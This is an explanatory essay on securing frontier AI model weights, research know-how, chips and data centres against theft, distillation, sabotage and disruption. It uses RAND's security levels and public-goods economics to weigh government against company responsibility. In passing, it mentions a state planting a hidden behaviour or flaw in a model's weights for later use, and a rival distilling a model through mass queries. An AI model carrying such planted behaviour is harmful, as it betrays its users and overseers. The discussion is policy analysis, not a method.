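# Protecting Advanced AI from Theft and Disruption: Public Goods, Market Failure and Government Regulation

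## What is being protected, and what makes something a public good

Advanced AI security means protecting AI models, and the knowledge and machines they depend on, from people who want to steal, damage or disable them. It is separate from AI safety, which concerns what the models themselves do, such as giving dangerous advice. Most of what needs protecting is held by a few frontier AI companies (those developing the most capable models of their time, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) and the firms that rent them computing power. People disagree about whether governments should help protect it, and much of the disagreement depends on the economic concept of a public good.

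### The assets and what they cost

An AI model of the kind behind a chatbot is stored as a file of numbers called model weights. During training, computers process enormous amounts of text and other data, adjusting the weights a little at a time to improve the model's answers. For the largest models, the file runs to terabytes, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the US non-profit research organisation RAND (2024). Much of the field's vocabulary comes from this report.

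The most expensive training runs now cost hundreds of millions of dollars each. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg uses data from the research group Epoch AI and finds that the record cost has risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. Using finished weights costs far less. RAND estimated in 2024 that it cost less than half a US cent per 750 words or so. Someone who obtains a copy of the weights therefore avoids nearly all of the expense. They still need chips to run the model and its architecture, the structure the weights fit into, but RAND thought an attacker might infer the architecture from the weights.

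Know-how is what a developer has learned about building such models. It consists of methods, code and experience, and is held in documents and in people's heads. A second RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), uses the term "algorithmic insights" for much the same thing. These insights include a model's design, the choice of its training data, techniques that improve it after its main training, and ways of running it faster or getting better answers from it.

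The cost of know-how is hard to determine because companies do not record it separately, but spending on research computing gives some idea. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, with only about $500 million going to the final training runs of the models it released. The rest went to experiments, synthetic training data, basic research and similar work. Epoch AI uses a reported figure of $4.1 billion for Anthropic's research computing in 2025. Salaries are an additional cost. In a 2024 study of development costs, Epoch AI put research staff at 29 to 49% of the total.

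A competitor who already knows which experiments worked can skip the others. Denain and Wu looked for signs of this at two smaller Chinese companies. If these companies are learning from the leaders, they should use a larger share of their research computing for final training runs. MiniMax used 22.6%, compared with OpenAI's 9.6%, but Z.ai's share was 12.3%, close to OpenAI's. With only three companies and wide margins of error, how much computing a follower can avoid is still a guess.

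Chips are the specialised processors that do the calculations for training and running models, and data centres are the buildings that house, power and cool them. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a data centre drawing one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, costs about $38 billion to build and equip and $0.9 billion a year to operate. The estimate is for a hypothetical, typical American facility. Most of the money goes on hardware, which accounts for $30 billion of a separate Epoch AI estimate of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. Hardware also wears out or becomes obsolete much sooner than the building. Epoch AI calculates that a one-gigawatt site costs about $7 billion a year if the hardware lasts seven years and about $13 billion a year if it lasts three.

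The company that owns a model's weights often does not own the building where they are stored. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports from the company's share prospectus that computing is Anthropic's largest operating expense, at $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic rents this capacity from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, three of which also compete with it. Partners will also manage the data centres that it has begun to lease for its own use. Protecting one model can therefore depend on the guards, staff and suppliers of several firms.

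### What an attack would mean

Theft is taking an asset, or a copy of it, without permission. Distillation is training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers routinely do this with their own models, but it becomes a threat when a rival does it against the owner's wishes. Sabotage is deliberately damaging or altering an asset. Disruption stops an asset from working for a time and may leave it otherwise unharmed.

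| Asset | Theft | Distillation | Sabotage | Disruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The thief can run and alter the model; the owner keeps the original | A rival's model acquires part of the ability, while the weights stay where they are | An intruder changes the numbers, for instance to plant a hidden behaviour | The file survives but nobody can use the model |
| Know-how | A rival skips years of experiments | The outputs give away some of what the developer learned | Altered code or false results mislead the researchers | Experiments stop; the knowledge remains |
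| Chips | The owner loses the hardware | Does not apply | Tampering makes the chips fail or leak data | The chips stand idle |
| Data centres | Thieves take equipment or data from inside | Does not apply | Damage to power, cooling or buildings can last for months | Every customer of the site loses service |

Weights and know-how are stolen by copying, so the owner, unlike the owner of a stolen chip, still has them afterwards and may not notice the theft. However, the owner is no longer the only one who has them.

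A thief who steals a model's weights has a working model at once, while one who steals know-how has nothing to run but can use the knowledge in every model they build afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A rival that obtained the technique before its inventors published it could have made each of its later models more useful. That gain depends on having chips, data and engineers, so stolen know-how is very valuable to a large company or a state but of little use to a lone criminal, who might still sell it.

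Know-how is also harder to guard than weights, which a company can keep on a few secured servers while limiting how anyone reads them. Know-how is spread across laptops, chat messages and the memories of staff, and even a small piece of it can be valuable. Experts at the workshop behind the 2026 RAND report said some of the field's most important ideas could leak through an overheard phone call.

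An attacker can distill a model by querying it as a customer would, without breaking in. Anthropic has disclosed that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from its Claude models this way, as Denain and Wu note.

Disruption does more harm the more others rely on the service. If hospitals, banks or armed forces depend on a data centre, its failure disrupts their work too. This is why some people propose treating AI as critical infrastructure. The term refers to systems whose failure would gravely harm a country's security, economy or public health, and in some countries it is a legal status.

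### Why AI counts as dual-use

A dual-use technology has both civilian uses and military or otherwise dangerous ones. *Double-edged tech*, a brief from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), uses the term more narrowly, for technologies with both civilian and military uses. It takes this definition from the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which 42 countries coordinate their export controls. Some American rules on pathogen research are broader and include any work that could endanger public health, crops or the environment.

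The ability to find flaws in software, for example, serves both purposes. A hospital's programmers can use a model to find and repair weaknesses in their code, while a military cyber unit can use the same model to find weaknesses in the code that runs an enemy's power grid and keep them for use in a war. Both kinds of use have begun. The share of companies with AI-based systems for managing their cyber defences rose from 17% in May 2023 to 55% in August 2024, according to figures that Nevo cites in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report* that state-associated groups use AI tools in cyber operations.

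Dual use gives foreign states a motive to steal models, in addition to the commercial motive that rival firms have. It also means that a theft can harm people unconnected to the company, because a thief with the weights can run the model without the owner's monitoring or restrictions.

### RAND's five security levels

How much protection is enough depends on who is attacking. RAND therefore sorted attackers into five classes by the people, time and money behind a single operation, and matched each class to a security level, from SL1 to SL5.

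| Level | Attacker it is meant to stop | Resources of one such operation | Who this includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers; indiscriminate mass attacks |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy opportunity | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers; skilled groups on low-priority jobs |
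| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled staff |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies in their standard operations | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with the help of a state | Many foreign intelligence services and state-sponsored groups |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, with methods years ahead of public knowledge | A handful of operations worldwide |

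RAND makes weaker claims for the higher security levels. It wrote that an SL4 system "can likely thwart most" of the class of operations it is meant to stop, but that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" of its own class. Even an SL4 system could fail, because the leading cyber powers can each mount more than a hundred operations of that class a year, and a company that stopped 95 of a hundred would still let five through.

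RAND based the scale on expert judgement. Its researchers interviewed 32 people, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies. The interviewees agreed far more about what weaker attackers could do than about what states could do, so SL4 and SL5 are the least certain part of the scale. The levels also measure only protection against theft and copying, so a power cut might still shut down the data centre of a company at SL4. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues have since defined a parallel set of levels for protecting know-how against the same five attackers. A company may reasonably aim for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its know-how.

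Security reviews place Anthropic and OpenAI at or just below the third level, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026). Reaching a higher level requires isolated buildings, strict vetting of staff, and limits on their travel and conversations. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think some of these measures may need a government's help. A company that adopted them would pay for them and slow its own research, while some of the benefit would go to others.

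### Private goods, club goods and public goods

A good is rival if one person's use leaves less for others. It is excludable if the supplier can keep out people who do not pay. The two properties are independent, so there are four combinations.

| | Supplier can keep people out | Supplier cannot keep people out |
|---|---|---|
| **One person's use leaves less for others** | Private good: bread | Common resource: a crowded fishery |
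| **One person's use leaves as much for others** | Club good: a subscription service | Public good: national defence |

When one family eats a loaf of bread, no one else can eat it, and the baker can refuse anyone who doesn't pay. In a crowded fishery on the open sea, each catch leaves fewer fish for others, but no one can turn other boats away, so the boats tend to take too many. A household can watch a film on a streaming service without leaving less of it for others, but the service can lock out non-subscribers. An army that deters invasion protects every resident, including newborns and tax evaders, and an additional resident does not reduce anyone else's protection.

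Both properties are matters of degree, and law or technology can move a good from one category to another. A coastal state, for example, makes its fishery excludable by issuing fishing licences. A good is not a public good just because it benefits the public or the state provides it. A school lunch is a private good even when the government pays for it.

The American economist Paul Samuelson put the idea into mathematics in *The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure* (1954). With a private good, the total X is the sum of what each of n people consumes:

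X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ

With what Samuelson called a collective consumption good, everybody consumes the whole amount at once:

X = x₁ = x₂ = … = xₙ

This definition captures non-rivalry alone; later economists added the condition that nobody can be kept out. Samuelson also derived a rule for how much of such a good to supply. Since one unit serves everyone, its worth to society is the sum of its worth to each person, and a society should go on adding units until the benefit of the last one, added up over all n people, equals its cost:

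MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC

Here MB is one person's benefit from one more unit, and MC is the cost of producing that unit. A market has trouble reaching this point because each buyer considers only their own MB rather than the sum, and, as Samuelson pointed out, each person gains by pretending to want the good less than they do.

### Externalities and the free rider

An externality is a harm or benefit to others that a person doesn't take into account when deciding what to do. A factory that pollutes a river harms the fishermen downstream, and a person who gets vaccinated protects unvaccinated neighbours. Nevo, who also worked on both RAND reports and argues for a large government programme, gives an example from AI security in which a foreign state plants a hidden flaw in a company's AI system and saves it for a war. The flaw doesn't reduce the company's profits in peacetime, so the company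 has little financial reason to search for it, even though it could seriously harm the country later. Economists call it a market failure when people ignore such effects and so produce too much of something harmful or too little of something useful.

A free rider benefits from what others provide without contributing to it. Suppose ten households live beside a river that floods. They can build a wall in layers, at $10,000 a layer, and each new layer helps less than the one below, because very high floods are rare.

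| Layer | Cost | Expected damage it saves each household | Expected damage it saves all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $10,000 | $12,000 | $120,000 |
| Second | $10,000 | $6,000 | $60,000 |
| Third | $10,000 | $3,000 | $30,000 |
| Fourth | $10,000 | $1,500 | $15,000 |
| Fifth | $10,000 | $800 | $8,000 |

Under Samuelson's rule, the wall should have four layers, because each layer costs $10,000 and the fourth prevents $15,000 of damage, while a fifth would prevent only $8,000. If the households split the $40,000 cost equally, each pays $4,000 and avoids $22,500 of expected damage, for a net gain of $18,500.

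If each household decides for itself, one of them might build the first layer at its own expense, because the layer would save it $12,000 and cost $10,000, though it would much rather a neighbour built it. No household would build the second layer alone, because it would spend $10,000 to save $6,000. The wall therefore stops at one layer, and the ten households together gain $110,000 instead of $185,000.

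A voluntary collection for the second layer has the same problem. Suppose the organiser asks every household for $1,000, and any shortfall reduces the layer's height and protection proportionally. If all ten pay, each saves $6,000 and is $5,000 better off. If one household keeps its money while the other nine pay, it is $5,400 better off. Not paying leaves a household $400 ahead however many others pay, because its own $1,000 buys it only $600 of protection. If all ten reason this way, the collection raises nothing.

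Real neighbours often do better than this because they meet again, can shame a household that did not pay, and can sign a contract that binds them all. The example therefore does not show that only a government can solve the problem. A local council can also solve it by levying $4,000 from each household and building the four layers, provided it knows roughly what the wall is worth to them. Without such arrangements, the upper layers go unbuilt. The households still buy the first layer for their own sake, much as an AI company with secrets to keep will pay for some security whatever anyone else does.

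The arithmetic also assumes that every contribution adds to the total. The economist Hal Varian distinguished three cases, which Cybersecurity Wiki's *System Reliability and Free Riding* summarises using the example of a city's defensive walls. The city's safety may depend on the builders' combined effort, on the height of the wall at its lowest point, or, where there are several walls, on the highest one. A thief seeking know-how that several AI companies share would presumably target the company with the weakest defences, so protecting that know-how looks more like the lowest-point case than the households' collection.

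### The question and three answers to it

People disagree about whether protecting advanced AI is a public good that justifies government intervention. One view is that the state should take responsibility, because much of the harm from a theft or an attack would fall on people outside the company and the most dangerous attackers are states. Another is that companies should protect what they own, since they know their systems best and have the most to lose commercially. A third is that AI knowledge should be shared, because one person's use of it leaves no less for others and secrecy keeps its benefits from people who could have them at little cost.

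## The case for making AI security a government responsibility

Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that the U.S. government must treat the security of frontier AI companies as a national security responsibility, "not a private business decision". They address their proposals to the president, who can direct federal agencies without new legislation from Congress.

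In *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a report from the Center for a New American Security, Egan, Michaels and Withers (2025) call the management of AI risks "a public problem in private hands". The risks they consider include misuse and malfunction as well as theft. Government laboratories led the development of nuclear technology, and the early internet grew out of research at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), so officials understood both technologies from the start. Modern AI, however, came from private companies. The private sector owns almost 94% of the computing power in the United States and has much of the expertise needed to understand AI's risks, but Egan and colleagues argue that it lacks both the national security knowledge and the commercial incentive to manage them in the national interest.

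### Why companies would spend too little

Nevo accepts that AI companies have strong incentives to protect their intellectual property, but gives two reasons they will still spend less on security than society needs.

One argument for government responsibility is that a company suffers only a fraction of the harm when someone compromises its systems, for example when a foreign state plants a flaw in peacetime to use in a war. That fraction shrinks as more organisations come to depend on AI. Google and Microsoft said in 2025 that AI was writing as much as 30% of their code, and the value of the US government's AI-related contracts rose almost 1,200% in the year to August 2023, to $4.6 billion. A flaw in a model that writes software could spread to the programs of a bank or an air force, which would bear most of the damage.

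Stolen research can do similar harm. In December 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency for electronic spying and code-making, told Axios that foreign intelligence services were targeting AI companies' "models, research, and people". Days earlier, Axios had reported that the agency feared China would steal the companies' work on encryption and use it to break codes, according to *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats* (Lotz, 2026). Such a theft would reduce a company's lead, but it would also expose everyone who relied on the encryption. *When the world's at stake* (War on the Rocks, 2025) describes a larger danger, that espionage or sabotage could help China overtake the United States in AI and gain military and economic superiority.

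Nevo's other reason is competition. A company that spends heavily on security has less to spend on chips and researchers, and falls behind rivals that don't do the same. Jeffrey Ladish, who once worked on security at Anthropic, guessed in a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, that reaching SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's budget. SL5 is the level meant to stop the most capable states. He thought commercial incentives might get companies to SL3, and some of them to SL4, but no further. Economists have formally modeled this kind of underinvestment.

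As evidence, Nevo pointed to what the companies had promised by August 2025. Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass deaths, and OpenAI had not committed to any specific level, even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism more likely. *Lock Down the Labs*, an essay from the 2024 series Situational Awareness, also criticises AI companies for comparing their security with that of "random tech startups" rather than that of defence projects. But a company may do better than it promises. The reviews that place Anthropic and OpenAI close to SL3 put them about where Ladish expected commercial incentives to take them.

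A government could address both of Nevo's problems by requiring every frontier company to reach a certain level of security at its own expense. No company would fall behind its competitors by complying, and each would have to guard against harm to outsiders. The two market failures therefore support regulation more directly than public spending or protection by the state. Supporters of a larger government role also need an argument about what companies are able to do.

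### Unequal means

Supporters of state responsibility say that expecting an AI company to defeat a foreign intelligence service is as unreasonable as expecting an airline to fight off a foreign air force. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, a 2025 opinion article in The Cipher Brief, argues that private companies lack the tools, legal authority and resources to counter a state.

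Money is probably the smallest part of this gap. The most capable attacker RAND describes spends up to $1 billion on an operation, while Egan and colleagues report that Meta, Amazon, Google and Microsoft together expected to invest up to $320 billion in AI in 2025. Legal authority and secret information are harder for a company to obtain. A company is not allowed to intercept a foreign ministry's messages to learn of a planned attack, arrest a spy on its staff or threaten the attacker's government with retaliation.

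A state can also combine many methods. Lohn (2026), in testimony to a US commission on China, said the Chinese Communist Party appears to treat hacking as one tool among many for acquiring American technology. It also buys compiled data from vendors and intercepts data in transit around the world. Yusuf Mahmood told a congressional committee in April 2026 that Chinese methods of stealing AI tend to escalate, and that the most extreme would draw on substantial support from the country's security services. He concluded that the US government must anticipate these threats and act first.

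A company can block accounts it suspects of distillation, but the rival can open new ones and loses little by trying again. A 2026 article in Just Security argues that technical defences have not changed rivals' incentive to keep trying, and proposes penalties that only a government can impose. These include putting the companies responsible on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to them, and imposing sanctions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president block transactions after declaring a national emergency. The article also suggests adding the companies to two official lists of Chinese companies with military ties, one of which bars Americans from investing in the firms on it.

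Governments have often failed to protect their own secrets, however. Ladish described how Chinese hackers stole plans for the F-35 fighter, whose intellectual property alone had cost the United States more than $50 billion. They broke into some of the fighter's less secure contractors and used that access to get into others. In another case they took 22 million records from the federal government's personnel office, including the forms on which applicants for security clearances disclose their debts and relationships. Ladish used these cases to show how strong the attackers are, but they also show that a government can fail to protect information even when it has strong reasons to do so.

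The argument from unequal means is therefore strongest for tasks that the law reserves to the state, such as spying and punishment. It gives less reason to think that officials would run a company's network better than the company's own engineers. Feith, writing in 2026 for the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, answers doubts about government competence in general terms, arguing that if the government lacks an ability that national security requires, it should build it.

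### A programme to reach SL5

Nevo's plan for doing so is the most detailed. It would take two or three years, with the White House coordinating the defence, intelligence, energy and commerce agencies.

The first part is publicly funded research. A leading AI company's software can contain billions of lines of code, too many for people to check by hand. Nevo wants DARPA to develop tools that rewrite risky code without changing what it does, and methods of formal verification, which prove mathematically that a program meets its specification. NSA experts would help companies audit the software they already use. The government would also release some of its own hardware technology, including tamper-resistant parts and shielding that stops equipment from leaking data through stray signals. The government has kept some of this technology secret.

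Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) recommended similar research in 2025. It gave the example of a more secure API, the channel through which customers' programs send requests to a model. If the government paid for the design and published it, every AI company could use it.

Nevo also proposes that the Commerce Department trace the parts of AI systems from factory to data centre, including their shipping routes, to find places where someone could tamper with them. The government might keep a reserve of critical components, as it does with oil.

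The second part is testing. Every three months, teams from the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA would attack the most important AI systems as a hostile state would. They would exploit software flaws unknown to the makers, break into buildings, deceive employees and test what a disloyal insider could do. Commercial testers cannot imitate all of this. Companies would have to fix serious weaknesses quickly, so this part of the plan imposes a requirement as well as offering help.

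The third part is intelligence. Agencies would look for foreign plots against AI companies and send out regular and emergency warnings. Since much of this material is classified, they would speed up security clearances for key company employees. CSET notes that some of it would still be too sensitive to share because it could reveal a source or method. But agencies could pass on what they have learned from running their own secure facilities.

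Companies would also need to share information with the government. The Cipher Brief article points out that companies use some models internally long before releasing them, or never release them, so Chinese hackers who broke in could know more about the most advanced American AI than American officials do. The article calls for a single federal agency to support AI companies, as the Department of Energy supports electricity companies, and for AI to be designated as critical infrastructure. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation also favours that designation.

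Under the fourth part, federal agencies would design background checks for employees with access to sensitive systems, which might require changes to employment law. Strict checks could drive away foreign researchers, on whom the companies depend. Khawam and Schnabel (2026), in *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, think companies can avoid this by matching the checks to the risk and not excluding people by nationality. Employees may also need protection. Nevo suggests it for those who could single-handedly undermine a critical system, and Frazier (2025), in *Is It Time for an AI Expert Protection Program?*, proposes a scheme for AI experts modelled on witness protection.

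The last and most expensive part is a data centre secure enough for SL5. According to Nevo, no existing facility can both make full use of a frontier model and defend it against the most capable states. The government would first study whether such a centre is feasible and whether it could convert an existing building. It would then build small pilot sites that run finished models but do not train new ones. Full-scale centres would follow at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and run them jointly with companies, as the Department of Energy does with its national laboratories.

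Tens of billions of dollars would buy little computing capacity by the industry's standards, since an ordinary one-gigawatt site costs about that much. Anthropic alone plans to spend up to $567 billion on computing. The secure centres could hold the models that matter most to national security, but most frontier AI would have to stay in commercial buildings.

### Building the option before deciding to use it

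Nevo proposes developing the tools for SL5 first and deciding later whether the government should make companies use them, pay companies to adopt them or leave the choice to each company. Nevo calls this creating "optionality".

The argument depends on how long the work takes. Nevo writes that if national security came to depend tomorrow on protecting AI from foreign states, the United States would still need years to become able to do it. CSET agrees that even developing the option to do so could take years, because a company cannot simply disconnect a model that many strangers use every day. Ladish cited a RAND estimate that some of the necessary research might take five years.

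No company could comply if the government required SL5 today, but waiting for clear proof of danger would leave the most important models exposed for years while the research was done. Starting the research early avoids both problems. If the danger never arrives, the public will have lost the money spent on the programme, but companies will not have had to slow down. Building in stages also limits the loss, since the government can stop after the feasibility study or the pilots.

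The option is much less useful if the government uses it too late. Nevo suggests that the pilot sites could take in models that prove critical after training, but this would not recover a copy that a spy made during training. To prevent that theft, officials would have to tighten security before they knew how dangerous the model was, and they would face the argument over cost and delay that the plan postpones.

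The United States has begun some of this work. In June 2026 the White House issued an executive order and a national security memorandum on AI, which Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* summarises. The memorandum directs the NSA to work with willing companies to run mock attacks, vet staff, harden data centres and do security research that the private sector could not do alone. The Department of Energy is to help commission new high-security computing facilities. These measures resemble much of Nevo's programme, but companies can decline the NSA's help.

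The government's capacity is also limited. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, to which Nevo gives several tasks, had lost about a third of its staff in a year and was on its third acting director when Horizon wrote. In October the White House set up an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief AI officer, wrote in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* that industry self-regulation can work, but that security will also require government involvement.

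### Subsidies for rich companies

An obvious objection is that taxpayers would be paying to protect some of the richest companies in the world. Private investment in American AI was $109.1 billion in 2024, according to Egan and colleagues, and better security would benefit the companies' shareholders.

Supporters can answer that the companies' wealth is irrelevant, because a company that can afford SL5 may still not buy it when most of the benefit would go to others. On this view, public money would pay for the benefit to others. The argument is persuasive for intelligence and for research that anyone can use, but weaker for a hardened building in which one company runs a profitable model. The government could charge rent for such a building or require the company to pay for its own.

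The Institute for Progress (IFP, 2025), a think tank that also published Nevo's essay, proposed another answer, in which the government would make it easier to build data centres and their power supply and require security commitments from the companies in return. The help would offset their security spending, so a careful company would not be at a disadvantage.

### Moral hazard

Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when someone else bears part of a loss. A driver whose insurance covers theft in full has less reason to lock the car. Similarly, an AI company that expects the government to stop foreign spies may cut its own security.

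Suppose a theft would cost a company $1 billion and has a 10% chance of happening each year. A security team costing $40 million a year would halve that chance. Government protection would also halve the chance, whether or not the company has a team.

| | Chance of theft per year | Company's expected loss | Cost of its team | Company's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No team, no government protection | 10% | $100 million | $0 | $100 million |
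| Team only | 5% | $50 million | $40 million | $90 million |
| Government protection only | 5% | $50 million | $0 | $50 million |
| Both | 2.5% | $25 million | $40 million | $65 million |

Without the government, the company hires the team, because its costs are $90 million with the team and $100 million without it. Once the government steps in, the company does better to dismiss the team, which cuts its costs from $65 million to $50 million. The chance of theft is then 5%, the same as before, so the only effect of the public's money is to save the company $40 million.

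The remedy is to protect only companies that keep their teams. The company's cost is then $65 million with protection and $90 million without it, so it accepts the condition and the chance of theft falls to 2.5%. IFP's proposal to offer help in exchange for commitments would work this way, as would Nevo's proposal to make companies fix the weaknesses government testers find. In *Ramping Up Corporate Counterintelligence*, Deeks and Eichensehr (2026) also want the government to demand more from companies. After an espionage scandal involving the chipmaker Nvidia, they called on Congress to investigate other companies at risk and push them to strengthen their defences.

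Some kinds of government help may not make companies careless. A warning that a foreign intelligence service is trying to recruit a company's engineers is useful only if someone at the company can act on it, so it makes a security team more valuable. Shared intelligence therefore carries less moral hazard than a government-run data centre, where the company might leave security to the government.

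Attaching conditions to government protection creates problems. Another RAND report, from 2025, warns that overly strict security requirements could limit innovation and shut out small firms. The government must also be willing to enforce the conditions. If the armed forces depend on a company's model, officials can hardly stop protecting it when the company breaks its promises, and the company knows this. Fining the company or giving its government contracts to a rival would be easier than withdrawing protection.

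## The case for leaving security to the companies

The opposing view is that AI companies should protect their own models without a special mandate, relying on ordinary law such as contracts, lawsuits for damages and criminal penalties for hacking. David Sacks, a technology investor who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, takes a similar position on AI safety, which he thinks is the developers' responsibility, according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026).

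The case for leaving security to the companies doesn't depend on their security being perfect. *Who's to Protect Cyberspace?*, written by the economists Coyne and Leeson in the early 2000s, gives the example of an attack that would do $500,000 of damage and cost $1 million to prevent. Society is better off letting that attack happen, so the best number of breaches is above zero.

A company's security also benefits others, but this externality alone does not show that the market has failed. *Is There a Cybersecurity Market Failure*, a paper from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, calls that inference a "colossal error". For example, a subsidy for the first layer of the flood wall would change nothing, because one household already has enough reason to build it.

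### What a theft costs the owner

Developers have a strong financial reason to protect a frontier model's weights from theft. Dean Ball, a policy researcher quoted in Willison (2026), says that developers recoup a significant fraction of a model's training cost in the first few months after release. Competitors then catch up and profit margins shrink. A rival that stole the weights before release could take much of this early income.

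However, a thief only copies the weights, so the owner loses at most the business that the thief takes away. That could be a great deal if a competitor sells the same model, but a foreign intelligence service that uses it to break into power companies takes no customers. Companies therefore have a much stronger commercial incentive to prevent industrial theft than to prevent espionage. The incentive also weakens as a model ages and earns less, even though the model could still be useful to a criminal group that has nothing as good.

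### Customers, recruits and insurers

Companies also have to satisfy customers who can go elsewhere. Coyne and Leeson describe security as something firms supply to help sell their other products. The payment service PayPal encrypts its customers' details because few people would use it otherwise, and this makes online trade safer for everyone. Similarly, a bank that sends confidential documents to an AI model will want to know who could read them.

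But the bank is worried about its own documents, and it loses nothing if a spy copies only the model's weights. Customers also have trouble telling good security from bad, so a company that spends more on security may not be able to charge more.

Recruits can put pressure on companies too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, writes that when a candidate joins the company because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few candidates have done so, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. His account is about responsible practices in general, and Anthropic benefits from its reputation for responsibility. Amodei does not think such pressure is enough, since the same essay calls for legislation.

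Insurers have a more direct interest because they pay when something goes wrong. Coyne and Leeson expect insurers to set security standards and charge careful companies less. Insurers lose money if their standards are too low and lose customers if they are too high, whereas a government inspector faces neither penalty.

Insurance is least likely to help against the most capable attackers. In 2022 the insurance market Lloyd's of London told its members to exclude the most severe state-backed attacks from stand-alone cyber policies. Coyne and Leeson themselves mention that Congress set up a federal programme in 2002 to back insurers against some terrorism losses, which suggests that private insurers struggled to carry such risks alone. In *Cyber Risk, Market Failures, and Financial Stability*, Kopp, Kaffenberger and Wilson (2017) found that financial firms were investing in security and buying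 cyber insurance, but still saw ways the private market could fail.

### Evidence from the internet and from finance

Coyne and Leeson support their argument with examples of private security that benefited outsiders. Microsoft set aside $5 million to reward people who helped catch the writers of computer viruses. In the first three years of Apache, a free program for running websites, 388 developers contributed 6,092 improvements and fixed 695 bugs. Other firms gave away basic security software to attract buyers for a paid version. Companies also hired "ethical hackers" to test their defences, a business that the research firm Gartner estimated at $1.8 billion in 2002.

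These examples disprove the claim that nobody will supply security unless forced to. They don't show how much security was missing, and Coyne and Leeson concede that donations at the time were not enough to protect the internet. Most of the examples also involve knowledge or software that its makers wanted to spread. Keeping a secret from a foreign state is a different task, and volunteers can't do it for a company.

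Powell (2005), in *Is Cybersecurity a Public Good?*, studied one industry, financial services. He found that firms were devoting a great deal of money, staff and planning to security, and that these investments were growing. The firms did not appear to be free riding or waiting for others to innovate. He reasoned that they would not spend so much unless they got enough of the benefit themselves, and concluded that the government need not worry about a general market failure.

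Heavy spending shows that security has a large private benefit, but a firm can spend heavily and still spend too little. The Cleveland Fed speech *Cybersecurity and Financial Stability* (2019) said that individual financial firms were investing a lot but that the country was probably still underinvesting. Banks were also poor examples of firms left to themselves, because American regulators already had rules on protecting customers' information when Powell wrote.

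Powell made another argument that is weaker for AI than for the internet. Tom Ridge, the former US homeland security secretary, had warned that any insecure computer anywhere could start a disaster. Powell replied that if this were true, American policy could not solve the problem, since many of those computers were abroad. Frontier AI is much more concentrated, so a US law could reach Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, although not every supplier.

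Private companies can even buy too much security. Kobayashi (2005), in *An Economic Analysis of the Private and Social Costs*, points out that uncoordinated spending on ordinary protection such as locks can exceed what is best for society. One reason is that a lock may just send the burglar next door, so neighbours spend money to shift crime onto each other. Kobayashi treats security information, such as a warning about a new method of attack, separately because it has the characteristics of a public good.

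### Joint defence by a few large companies

If companies benefit from one another's warnings, they could organise the exchange themselves. The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups find this easier than large ones. Suppose a shared good costs C and is worth V to the whole group, and one member receives a fraction F of that value. The member will pay the entire cost alone if

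F × V > C

A service that watches for attacks on AI companies might cost $20 million a year and save the industry $100 million. A company that receives 30% of the benefit would save $30 million, so it would rather pay for the whole service than go without. If the industry consisted of fifty equal companies, each would save only $2 million and none would pay for the service alone. They could share the cost, but fifty companies would find it harder to agree than five, and they would be less likely to notice if one stopped contributing.

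Even a small group may buy too little of a public good, as the households by the river did. Its smaller members can also leave the largest one to pay, which Olson called the exploitation of the great by the small.

The Frontier Model Forum is a test of his theory. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded this industry body in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about weaknesses in AI systems, threats to them, and capabilities that could be dangerous. No law required this. Because the Forum can limit its warnings to members, it supplies a club good, and a company that wants the warnings has a reason to join and contribute.

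Sharing information is an undemanding form of cooperation, however. It doesn't require members to isolate their servers or slow their research, the measures companies are most tempted to skimp on. A company may also hesitate to tell its competitors that someone has broken into its network. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, adds that AI companies that exchange information directly risk breaking antitrust law and may need a government or private intermediary.

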